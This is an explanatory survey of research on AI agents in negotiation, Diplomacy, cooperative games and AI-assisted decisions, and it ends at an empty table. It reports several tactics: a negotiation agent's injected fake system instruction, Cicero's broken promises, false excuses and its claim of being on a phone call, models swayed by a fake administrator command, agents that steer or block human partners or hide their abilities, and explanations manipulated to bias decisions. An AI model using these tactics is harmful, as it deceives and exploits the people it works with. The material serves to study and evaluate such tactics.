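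People and AI models have different bargaining habits. In Shah, Agarwal and colleagues' *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a seller would accept no less than $225,000 for a house and a buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. Two small OpenAI models, bargaining with copies of themselves, typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the full $10,000 between the two limits. Some of the models playing the seller revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions. Asking for the lowest price is a good tactic against a seller like that, but it works poorly on most people.

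A competition at MIT produced a more extreme example. Entrants wrote instructions for language-model agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental contract and a job. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that an entry called Inject+Voss claimed the most value. It sent opponents a message disguised as a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from opening to final. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the message promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". A person would probably find this odd. Opposing agents' ratings of the experience of negotiating with Inject+Voss were in the bottom 4% of the competition.

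Some ordinary human tactics carried over to the agents. Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals, while those instructed to be domineering earned more per deal. One entry, The Art of the Deal, was instructed to be ruthless, and so many opponents walked away that it earned little. These are correlations between entries, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways.

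An agent can also be warm without being generous. Another entry, Therapist 2.0, was instructed to build rapport and then use whatever it learned by listening to get as much as it could. It did well for itself, and its opponents rated it highly. Such an agent looks for information it can exploit while making the other side less likely to refuse, and it would be worth testing with people.

### What refusal protects

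People sometimes turn down money because an offer seems unfair. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, studied this with 78 participants at the University of Osaka. In their game, two players divide 100 points. The first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses, they make a counteroffer. If the first player refuses that, they make a final offer, and if the second player refuses it, both get nothing. Each delay multiplies the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

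If both players cared only about points, the first could work backwards.

1. In the last stage, the first player could keep practically all 100 points. One stage earlier, that prospect is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60.
2. In the middle stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60 and could keep 40. At the start, those 40 points are worth 0.4 × 40 = 16.
3. The first player should therefore open by offering 16, and the second should accept.

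Almost nobody made an opening offer that low. People offered an average of 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to an AI agent running on GPT-5.4. They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 openings with another person, but in only 9 of 130 with the AI. People who were offered less than half accepted 85.3% of the time when the offer came from a person and 86.0% when it came from the AI, so they were about equally willing to refuse either.

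The AI nearly always opened by offering 40 points. Delay cuts the second player's points to 0.4 of their value, so even winning all 100 points in the next stage would have been worth only 40. People still turned down 18 of the AI's openings, and their counteroffers asked for about 81 points on average, which would have been worth 32.

By the definition used so far, this looks like a bias, because the person gives up points with no chance of winning them back. But it also protects people from an agent that expects it. Offering 40 with an 86% chance of acceptance earns the agent about 52 points on average, leaving aside anything it might earn after a refusal. An offer of 30 would earn more only if at least 74% of people accepted it, and an offer of 16 only if at least 62% did. The experiment can't show whether they would, because the AI almost always offered 40. An agent trained to maximise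 its points against a model of these people would have to account for their refusals, even though it had no interest in fairness.

People who refuse low offers also protect those who would accept them. An agent that knows only the average refusal rate has to make decent offers to everyone, including people who would have accepted 16. An agent that can predict each person's response can make low offers to those who will accept them, so better individual prediction would hurt the most accommodating people first.

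People also refused less often when Fu and colleagues linked the AI's earnings to another participant's pay. In this third condition, they accepted 97.6% of the AI's unfair offers. Fu and colleagues think this is because refusing would now hurt a person. However, participants had learned only that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some may have accepted because they thought they would share in its winnings. If Fu and colleagues are right, a company's bot could reduce refusals by mentioning the small business it represents, whether or not the business needs the money.

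Other experiments have had mixed results on how people treat AI negotiators. Fu and colleagues describe a repeated game by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which people refused bad offers from an AI more often than similar offers from humans. They also describe work by Shen and Jin (2024), who found that people's counteroffers stayed closer to the original offer when it came from an algorithm, because people thought the algorithm was better informed. The effect was stronger among people from poorer backgrounds. The purchases in the study were imagined, so the effect on real spending is uncertain, but a pricing agent could profit from such a habit without making an offer that anyone would call unfair.

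A preference for fair deals can protect people only from inequality they can see. One-for-one swaps in Qian and colleagues' game can hide it. Suppose a person values red chips at 30 cents and blue at 35, while an agent values red at 90 cents and blue at 20. If the agent gives one blue chip for one red, the person gains 5 cents and the agent gains 70. The swap looks even to the person, who can count the chips but can't see what they are worth to the agent. Similarly, a shopper who talks a seller down from an inflated price can see the discount but not how much the seller still gains.

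Whether people refuse a bad deal also depends on their alternatives. Jared Curhan, one of the MIT competition's organisers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that someone with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side treats them badly. An agent that can recognise such a person has little reason to moderate its first offer.

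## Promises and trust in Diplomacy

In *Diplomacy*, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, players make agreements every turn but don't have to keep them. An AI agent playing the game has to predict which promises people will keep, and people have to judge the agent's promises in the same way.

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling one power, and a map with 34 supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and anyone who gets 18 centres wins. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's. Equally strong units block each other, so an attack usually needs support, often from a neighbour who could invade the attacker instead.

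Suppose a player who moves an army away from a border would gain one centre if the neighbour keeps a promise of peace, and lose two if the neighbour attacks. The move gains centres on average only if the neighbour keeps the promise more than two thirds of the time. The player can't wait to see what the neighbour does, because everyone moves at the same time.

### Why practising against copies fails

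Libratus could do without records of human play because an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average in two-player poker. That guarantee disappears when players need to cooperate. Players can work together using many different conventions, and an agent that practises only with copies of itself may settle on some that no human uses. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example, because an agent that invented its own language would almost certainly not arrive at English.

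Several agents played a 200-game tournament with 62 people in no-press Diplomacy, where players send no messages and can only signal through their moves, for instance by supporting a unit that doesn't need it. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew that one player was a program but not which. Under a common scoring rule, a player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares, so seven equal players would average 14.3%. An agent called DORA, which had learned entirely from self-play and was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, averaged 13%. It ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

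An expert who reviewed DORA's games without knowing which agent had played them wrote that it didn't seem to account for vindictiveness. When it played Turkey, for example, it repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia would not attack. An agent trained against copies of itself that play only for score is unlikely to learn about grudges.

A network trained on recorded games to copy human players can predict their moves well, but it often plays worse than they do.

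### Planning that stays close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two approaches in a method called piKL. It starts from τ, a prediction of how often people choose each move, which a neural network learns from recorded games. It then looks for the policy π that maximises

expected value of π − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

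D(π ‖ τ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy departs from human play. It is the average of ln(π(a)/τ(a)) over the moves that the policy makes, so it is zero if the policy matches human play and large if the policy relies on moves people rarely choose. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. The policy that maximises this expression is

P(a) = τ(a) · exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ τ(b) · exp(v(b)/λ)

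This is the softmax rule with 1/λ in place of β and each option weighted by how often people choose it, so it can represent a preference for one of two equally good moves.

Suppose people play A 90% of the time and B 10%, although A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. With λ at 1, A's weight is 0.9 and B's is 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.27, so the policy chooses B 0.27/1.17 = 23% of the time. A lower λ gives more weight to the difference in value.

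| λ | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.46 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% |

With λ at 1, always choosing B would earn 1 minus a penalty of 2.30, or −1.30. Copying people exactly would earn 0.10, and the 23% policy earns 0.16 after its penalty, the highest possible total.

In Diplomacy, the value of a move depends on what the other six players do. The program therefore computes a policy for every player, recalculates the value of each move against those policies, and repeats this until the averages settle.

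Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on recorded human games and against other programs. With λ at 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as well as a plain imitation program, and scored 1.4 times as much as that program in games against six copies of it. With λ at 0.001, it predicted people's orders better than a search with no penalty and scored slightly higher.

Bakhtin, Wu and their coauthors used this method to build an agent called Diplodocus. When it predicts how a game will go, it repeatedly draws each player's λ at random from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, because some people stick to common moves more than others. After the first turn, it always chooses its own move with λ at 0.0001. It therefore predicts fairly human behaviour from others while playing close to a best response itself.

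Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% in the tournament, the best results among participants who played more than two games. An agent trained as a plain best response to the imitation model averaged 23%. The standard errors were about 4 points, so the games with people don't show which approach is better. The gap was much clearer against a pool of other programs, where the Diplodocus versions scored 28–29% and the best-response agent scored 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues think the plain best response relied too much on flaws in the imitation model and on blunders that people seldom make, much as best responses did in poker.

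### What the penalty does not protect

The penalty keeps the agent's predictions realistic and discourages it from adopting conventions that people wouldn't recognise. It doesn't protect human players, because it penalises unusual moves, not harmful ones, and betraying an ally is normal in Diplomacy.

A small λ hardly discourages betrayal, even where people rarely betray. By the formula above, B becomes more likely than A once its extra value exceeds λ · ln(τ(A)/τ(B)). Suppose values are shares of the final score, and people in a given position stay loyal 99% of the time and attack 1% of the time. With λ at 0.0001, attacking becomes more likely than staying loyal once it adds about 0.05 percentage points to the expected score.

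*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Diplodocus's successor, Cicero, about a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres early on, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units for no tactical purpose, and he read both as offers of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly open, Diplodocus immediately launched what he called "a crippling attack".

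This resembles the trust game, in which MAX repaid generously and then stopped. Zijlstra would have lost just as much whether or not the agent planned this from the start, and it may not have. One of the three experts who reviewed the tournament games noticed that a version of Diplodocus seemed to reassess its alliances every turn. An agent like that could offer friendship sincerely, in the sense that its moves suited an alliance at the time, and still attack as soon as the position changed.

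People normally play Germany with armies, but Diplodocus built mostly fleets and left its western border weak. According to Zijlstra, most players playing France had a chance to attack but didn't, because they thought a naval Germany was no threat to them. He has since copied parts of Diplodocus's style, though he finds the full opening uncomfortably risky.

All three reviewers named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about how cooperative it was. One rated Diplodocus-High's cooperation as low, while another called it very strong in one game and self-defeating in others. The first reviewer preferred Diplodocus-Low partly because they could easily predict what would make it change alliances, which a human opponent might be able to exploit.

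### How Cicero linked its messages to its moves

Cicero plays the full game, including private messages in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how it connects these messages with strategy. The explanation below is simplified.

1. Cicero predicts every player's moves with a version of piKL. The human model behind the prediction takes account of the board and of Cicero's conversation with that player.
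2. It chooses the move that does best against these predictions, with a small penalty for departing from what a person would do after the same conversation.
3. Before writing to a player, it considers the moves that this player seems likely to make and picks the one that would help Cicero most.
4. A language model writes a message that fits both moves, which together form the "intent" of the message.
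5. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the intent, or would reduce the expected value of Cicero's planned move.
6. Cicero recalculates the intent whenever it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, it plays its latest plan.

In the third step, Cicero uses its predictions to influence other players by asking for whichever believable move is best for itself. The request can still suit both sides. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered to end a fight with England. When England accepted, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and it pulled back its own fleet. When England instead replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero put the chance of an attack at about 90% and attacked first. In a third version, England also asked Cicero to abandon two positions, and Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies in place.

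Meta entered Cicero in an online league in 2022, where it played 40 games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Their case rests mainly on the link between its messages and its moves. They trained the language model on human messages labelled with the moves that each one implied. Another model, trained on conversations in which players didn't appear to be lying, supplied the labels. During play, Cicero based its messages about the current turn on the move it planned to make. Experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version whose language model wasn't given planned moves. In a separate test, one of Cicero's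 filters caught 65% of contradictory messages.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined records of Cicero's games and reached the opposite conclusion. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would help defend the North Sea against any invader, and once England believed this, it told Germany they could attack. In the same game, it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed that Germany join it in attacking England. In another game, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to, and said it had expected Russia to betray it first.

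The usual defence is that Cicero's plans changed. It recalculated its intent after every message, so a promise could match its plan when sent but not a minute later. This could well explain the demilitarised zone case. Park and colleagues argue that it can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had arranged the attack with Germany before it reassured England. They also hold that an honest commitment requires the speaker to mean it at the time and then keep it, so breaking a promise because plans changed still violates the commitment, even if the speaker meant it.

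A change of plan doesn't excuse Cicero's silence, because it could have warned the other player that it no longer meant to keep its promise. But a warning would usually have helped that player defend, and Cicero's value filter was designed to block messages that hurt its position. Zijlstra recalled that when Cicero decided to betray someone, it often stopped writing to them because the filter rejected every honest message it could send. On the next turn, it would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time. People frequently accepted this and kept cooperating.

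The honesty mechanism does not block that apology because an intent covers only planned moves, not past events. The same gap allowed a message quoted by Park and colleagues. Cicero had gone offline for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's promises about later turns were based even less on its own plans, because it planned only the current turn. The part of each intent that covered later turns came from a model of what people usually do. Cicero also had no model of how its messages would affect a relationship over a whole game. It is therefore unlikely that Cicero worked out long deceptions in advance, although the word "premeditated" in *AI Deception* suggests that it did. But these limits also seriously weaken the claim that Cicero was honest, since alliances are mostly about later turns.

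A promise also had little effect on Cicero's choice of move, because the penalty in its second step used a λ of only 0.003. Even if a promise made people 99% likely to stay loyal and 1% likely to attack, Cicero would attack if doing so raised its expected score by more than about 1.4 percentage points.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. When Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero largely honest, they mean that its messages usually matched its plan at the time. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth, whatever the system intends. Cicero could be honest in the first sense and still deceptive in the second.

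Players of Diplomacy accept that others may lie to them about the game, but it is less clear that they agreed to play against an AI. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but the researchers revealed only after the study that Cicero was an AI. The message about a girlfriend was worse than a lie about the North Sea because it misled the player about whether they were dealing with a person.

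### Tactics or persuasion?

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Cicero broke its word, which a few striking transcripts can't show. The study used 24 new games with 69 human players. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. This time the players knew they were facing a bot. They recorded their planned moves before negotiating and marked which messages, sent or received, they considered lies.

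Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have been expected to win about 14 if all the players had been equally skilled. It also finished with more centres than people playing the same power. As Austria, for example, Cicero averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0.

Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people, while people succeeded with one another in 21.1%. An attempt counted as successful if the other player adopted a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan. Some of this difference may come from Cicero's design, since it chose its requests from moves that it already considered likely and so had fewer chances to change a player's plan. Players may also have been warier than those in the original league because they knew a bot was present.

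Another test compared copies of Cicero that could talk with copies that couldn't, in 180 games without human players. The best form of communication added an estimated 0.2 centres, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Together, these results suggest that Cicero won mainly through tactics. Talking may still help against people, who might attack a neighbour that never replies.

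People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from humans. Yet an automatic detector found broken commitments in only 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, about half the 1.5% rate between people. Only about half of the cases the detector flagged were real, so the comparison is more useful than the exact rates. Some broken commitments are plans that changed without notice, which Wongkamjan and colleagues count as deception because the other player still acts on a false belief.

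People reported lying more often to Cicero than to other humans. They marked 273 messages to Cicero as lies, about 5% of those they sent it, and 45 messages to other humans, about 2%. The researchers suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold a grudge. If so, players had noticed a habit of the agent and were exploiting it.

### General-purpose language models

Later research has moved to language models not built for Diplomacy. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had such models play full games. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared how models and people negotiate. Neither study had models play against people.

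| Test | Live human players | What the agents faced |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues (piKL) | None | Other programs and recorded human moves |
| Bakhtin and colleagues (Diplodocus) | 62 | Six people a game, without messages |
| Bakhtin and colleagues (Cicero) | 82 | People, with messages |
| Wongkamjan and colleagues, 24 games | 69 | Two to four people a game and copies of Cicero |
| Wongkamjan and colleagues, 180 games | None | Copies of Cicero |
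| Duffy and colleagues | None | Other language models |
| Li and colleagues | None | Excerpts from old human games |

Duffy and colleagues studied four language models, all since superseded, that each played eight games as France. They used one language model to find promises in the players' messages and another to check whether the next orders kept them. Overall, the four models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises, but the rate depended heavily on what they had promised.

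| Model | Neutrality | Defence | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

The models broke 60–78% of their promises to attack together or to support another unit. The researchers suggest that models make promises that are easy to keep and break those that would limit them most. Incompetence could also explain much of this pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires one exact order, and models often got support orders wrong. The model that judged whether promises were kept counted a failure to act as a broken promise. It was also fallible, since its repeated checks agreed only moderately.

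These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, not of promises. But given these rates, another player would have been unwise to rely on these models for support, regardless of why they failed to provide it.

In another of the study's tests, a model played Turkey, which every other power regarded as an enemy, and tried to win them over. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command also worked well and produced much larger shifts in allegiance. All the targets were copies of Mistral Small, so the ranking may reflect that model more than persuasion in general.

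Li and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in about 4,000 archived human games. Players who discussed specific moves more often tended to gain more centres that year (a correlation of 0.24), as did those who built rapport more often (0.20). Apologies, compliments and reassurance were more weakly correlated with gains. Talking more may not have caused the gains, because players in strong positions have more units to discuss and more people who want to deal with them. But winners used more of these tactics than losers with the same number of centres, so position does not fully explain these correlations.

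The researchers then gave three fairly small models 1,000 situations from those games and had them write the next message. The models' mix of tactics differed from people's, especially in how they shared personal thoughts or offered reassurance. Further training on 18,420 human messages brought all three closer to the human mix. The researchers did not test whether this made the models better players or more trustworthy. They had chosen the training messages from turns after which the sender gained centres, whether or not the sender had kept their promises, so a reassuring message that preceded a successful betrayal would have counted as a good example.

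## Steering a teammate in cooperative tasks

A *Diplomacy* agent may gain territory by breaking a promise, but an agent that shares a single score with a person has no such incentive, because whatever lowers the person's score lowers its own. It may still be able to raise the score by pushing the person into a role they didn't choose, standing in their way or keeping them ignorant. The score doesn't measure whether the person agreed to this or would rather have done something else.

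Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of *Overcooked* that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019. Two cooks move around a small kitchen divided into squares. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. The cooks can't send each other messages. Some kitchens are so cramped that the cooks collide, and in one, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.

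### Agents that wait for people to give way

The agents trained only with copies of themselves did poorly with people, probably in part because they had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, one such agent used only the top pot. It waited for the person to take a soup from there while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents usually expected everyone to go round in one direction during each part of the task. When people came the other way, the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way.

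The agent trained with a model of human play was more flexible. It tended to accept the person's choice of route when carrying onions, but kept to the shorter path when fetching soup with a plate. It still had trouble with unusual situations. According to *OvercookedV2* (2025), all the 2019 agents could stall if a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion.

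People also adapted to the agents. Some learned the route an agent always took with its soup and kept out of the way, which may be why the self-trained agents did less badly with the study's 60 participants than with simulated people. These agents had no model of people and weren't exploiting a habit. But an agent that practised with partners who learn to give way could discover that it does better by not giving way itself. The agent trained with the 2019 human model couldn't discover this, because that model never learned from its partner.

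A team's score doesn't show which partner adapted. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people working with an AI partner favoured delivering dishes over filling pots, while the team's performance stayed about the same. The agent may have caused this, or people may enjoy delivering dishes. Asking players is one way to find out more. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played with six kinds of agent and described their experience of each.

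### Simulated partners with hidden preferences

An agent can learn to cope with varied partners without any recordings of people. The designer first trains a pool of simulated partners, then trains the agent with partners drawn from the pool at random. The agent has to work out from each partner's behaviour how to cooperate with it. In an early version called fictitious co-play, the partners differed in their conventions and skill, but all had trained to maximise the game's score.

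A person may pursue a goal that none of the agent's training partners pursued. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so every partner in the ordinary training pool learned to make only onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, an agent trained with that pool added onions, which made the soup worthless.

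To prevent this, the researchers gave some simulated partners preferences of their own.

1. They listed events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and gave each event a random weight. A partner's hidden reward was the number of times each event happened, multiplied by its weight and added up.
2. They trained each partner to maximise its hidden reward, alongside a second player that maximised the game's score.
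3. They removed partners that behaved too much like others, and filled half the pool with partners that wanted the game's score.
4. They trained the final agent to maximise the game's score with partners from this pool.

A partner whose hidden reward gives tomatoes a high weight and onions a negative one will make tomato soup even though it is slower. Yu and colleagues proved that any fixed way of playing has some hidden reward that can account for it. The proof doesn't cover people who change their play in response to the agent, and a weighted list of events can express only some of the possible rewards.

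The method made the most difference with stubborn partners. When a scripted partner only put tomatoes in pots, the new agent's team averaged 277.9 points, compared with 15.6 to 23.3 for three rival methods. When the partner spent half its time delivering soup, the new agent's team averaged 234.6 and the others 165 to 180. When the partners were models of ordinary human play, the new agent was clearly ahead in only one of three kitchens.

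Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, also played with the agents. During free play, they preferred the new agent. When told to score as highly as possible, they did about equally well with every agent in the two simplest kitchens. In the tomato kitchen, only the new agent added tomatoes to a tomato soup that was already started. In a kitchen with several recipes, teams with the new agent averaged 383 points, while the others averaged 317 to 324. But much of that lead probably came from its use of a pot that the other agents neglected, which has little to do with following players' preferences.

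Yu and colleagues call all such preferences biases, whether someone makes tomato soup by mistake, because they misjudge the distance, or just because they like tomatoes. The agent treats both cases the same way, and it helps with the tomato soup only because that earns more points than spoiling it. If keeping the person away from the tomatoes earned still more, its training objective would favour that.

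### Moving a plate and blocking the onions

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents to change their partners' behavior. They altered the rules of *Overcooked* so that ordinary play was no longer best. Soups counted double in one kitchen if the human delivered them, and in another if they were made only of tomatoes.

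The agents learned from recordings of people playing in pairs and never practised in a simulated kitchen. Offline reinforcement learning uses such recordings to estimate how much reward each action eventually leads to. The version used here also lowers the estimates for actions that the recordings contain little evidence about, since those are the least reliable.

This method can combine parts of different recorded games into a new tactic. For example, in one recording a player changes their mind about serving and leaves a plate on a counter. In another, a player notices a plate nearby, picks it up and serves the soup. The agent can learn from these recordings that leaving a plate near its partner makes the partner more likely to serve.

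The recordings included 20 long games under the ordinary rules. In five more, one player earned a small bonus for moving ingredients to counters, without the other player knowing. Hong and colleagues recalculated the rewards under the new rules, trained the agent and tested it with ten people. The agent scored higher than agents that imitated the recordings and than one trained by fictitious co-play. In one game, it put a plate near the person and went to fetch ingredients, and the person put down an onion to serve the soup. The researchers confirmed that nobody in the recordings had used this tactic.

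A second agent also inferred its partner's current strategy. A neural network compressed the last few steps of the game into a short list of numbers. The network was trained to produce numbers that helped predict what would happen next and to avoid sudden changes in them. The agent chose its moves based on these numbers and the state of the kitchen.

The researchers tested this agent in two kitchens where tomato-only soups counted double. It blocked its partner when they seemed to be heading for the onions, and went back to its own work once they turned towards the tomatoes. With the same ten people, it outscored agents that didn't infer a strategy, including one that had the same history but wasn't separately trained to summarise it.

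To test whether the extra points came from steering, Hong and colleagues paired all the agents with a scripted partner that always took onions and could not be influenced. The agents then scored about the same, so the better results with people probably came from changes in what the people did. The researchers also point out that teams scored much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because the pots start empty and some of that rise would happen anyway.

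The people steered this way shared in the higher score, just as investors could gain from playing with the fair-minded agent in the trust game. But the score doesn't show whether they minded being blocked. Telling them that tomato soup was worth double might have worked just as well and would have left the choice to them, but the game had no way to send messages. Blocking someone's path is a form of pressure, which some philosophers count as manipulation even when it involves no deception.

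Steering also becomes harmful if the agent has the wrong objective, which is why Hong and colleagues call it a "double-edged sword." Suppose the bonus moves from tomatoes to onions, so that an onion soup earns 40 points and a tomato soup 20, but nobody updates the agent. A person who knows the new rule heads for the onions, and the agent blocks their way. The team loses 20 points on every soup the agent diverts. An agent that couldn't steer would waste only its own work, but this one also wastes its partner's, and it does more damage the better it steers.

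The agent can't tell from someone's movements whether they have misunderstood the rules, know something it doesn't, or simply prefer onions. Hong and colleagues say the next step is to make agents properly uncertain. An agent unsure which soup was worth more could treat a person's persistence as evidence and step aside. Steering has also become an explicit design goal. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) proposes an "influence-based team steering" method for *Overcooked* teams of two or three.

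### When keeping a partner ignorant raises the score

A robot with the same goal as its human partner can still do better by hiding what it can do. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) shows this with a person and a robot that move together along a line from 0 to 2. They start at 0.6 and have five steps. Reaching the block at 0 earns them 1 point, and reaching the one at 2 earns them 2 points. In each step, the person can move them 0.2 and the robot can move them 0.1. A capable robot can push either way, but a limited one can push only towards 0. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

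If the person heads for the far block throughout, the team reaches it only if the robot is capable, so the expected score is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The near block earns 1 for certain. If the person could recognise the robot's type after one step, they could start towards the far block and turn back if the robot was limited, which would raise the expected score to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But the person in the example learns too slowly for this. A capable robot therefore does best by heading for the near block, exactly as a limited one would, so the person never learns that it could have helped reach the far block.

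In the researchers' simulations, hiding the robot's type was more often best when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly. In experiments with people, 30 participants shared control of a simulated car for three steps at a time, and 13 others built towers with a real robot arm. Some robots followed the best policy for the shared score, which hid their type, and others were rewarded in training for revealing it. People scored higher with the robots that hid their type in both experiments, and they liked the two kinds about equally. In the tower task, participants' guesses about whether the arm was capable were right 48% of the time when it hid its type, no better than chance, and 75% of the time when it was trained to reveal it.

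The secretive arm chose the same block whatever its type, so it was easier to match, as Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge. This may have helped, rather than people's ignorance of its type. Matching the robot's block earned half a point and failing to match it lost half a point, while a taller block added only a tenth. A factory worker who will use the same arm for a year has much more to gain from knowing what it can do, and in the simulations openness generally worked better in longer interactions.

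### Chess engines that suit weaker partners

A strong chess engine can be a poor teammate, because its best move may depend on a follow-up that a weaker partner won't find. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a form of team chess. Each side has a strong engine and a weak one, and a coin flip before every move decides which one plays. The weak engine was Maia, trained to imitate people at around the 20th percentile of players on the website Lichess. The strong engine to beat was Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero.

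The best of the new engines in this format, the "expector", considers who might play the next two moves and what each would choose. As an invented example, suppose one move gives its team a 90% chance of winning if the strong engine plays next for the team but 40% if Maia does, while another gives 75% and 70%. The first move averages 65% and the second 72.5%, so the expector picks the second. With Maia as its partner, the expector took 66.5% of the points against Leela and another Maia, counting a draw as half a point. In ordinary chess against Leela, it took only 14%.

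On average, each of the expector's moves reduced its side's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, 0.21 more than each of Leela's moves reduced its own side's chance (1.16). But the Maia on the expector's side lost 3.37 points a move, 0.84 less than the Maia on the other side (4.21).

That difference came from both helping its partner and tricking the other side. After the expector moved, the opposing Maia's next move was worse by an estimated 1.38 points. Its partner Maia's next move improved by 1.88 points if Leela had played in between, but by only 0.61 if the opposing Maia had. Hamade and colleagues think the expector chose moves that trapped the opposing Maia, when it could, over moves that helped its own. All three new engines induced errors in the opposing Maia, but only two measurably improved their partner's next move.

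In "hand and brain" chess, the strong engine names a type of piece and the weak one decides how to move it. The most successful new engine took about 60% of the points, even though its partner played slightly worse than Maia would have without instructions. It seems to have won partly by leaving its opponents in difficult positions. After it overruled its partner's choice of piece, its opponents' next move worsened their position by 4.8 points on average, compared with 3.8 after Leela did the same.

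Both teams included a Maia, so training that rewards wins favours tricking the opposing Maia as well as helping the partner. Anyone who wanted an engine to coach beginners would need to measure the partner's moves as well as the team's wins.

Traps can also fail when the human model is slightly wrong. Engines designed for the weak Maia did not always work well with a stronger version, perhaps because the stronger version avoided their riskier traps. The expector still won clearly in 18 of 23 tests where the weak players imitated particular people, though its median share was only 53.3%. No people played in any of these experiments.

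### Advice that works on the person

An adviser can steer someone by choosing which reasons to show them. Li and Yin tested this in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (NeurIPS 2024). People made four kinds of decision: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. An AI system gave them a recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each feature or word counted for or against it.

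The researchers first recorded 272 people making these decisions and trained a small neural network to predict a person's yes-or-no decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. To produce an explanation, they started from random scores and kept adjusting them until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The scores still had to add up to support the AI's actual recommendation. The method needed no access to the AI system, so the explanation was unrelated to how the system had reached its recommendation.

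In the harmful version, the researchers tried to bias people's decisions against particular groups, for instance by leading them to predict high incomes for men and low ones for women, and reoffending for Black defendants but not for white ones. In the helpful version, they tried to steer people toward the answer from a statistical method that combines human and AI judgments and is usually more accurate than either. Nearly 1,200 people took part in the tests, and the comparison groups saw explanations from two standard methods, SHAP and LIME.

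| Decision | Human model's accuracy | Harmful explanations | Helpful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
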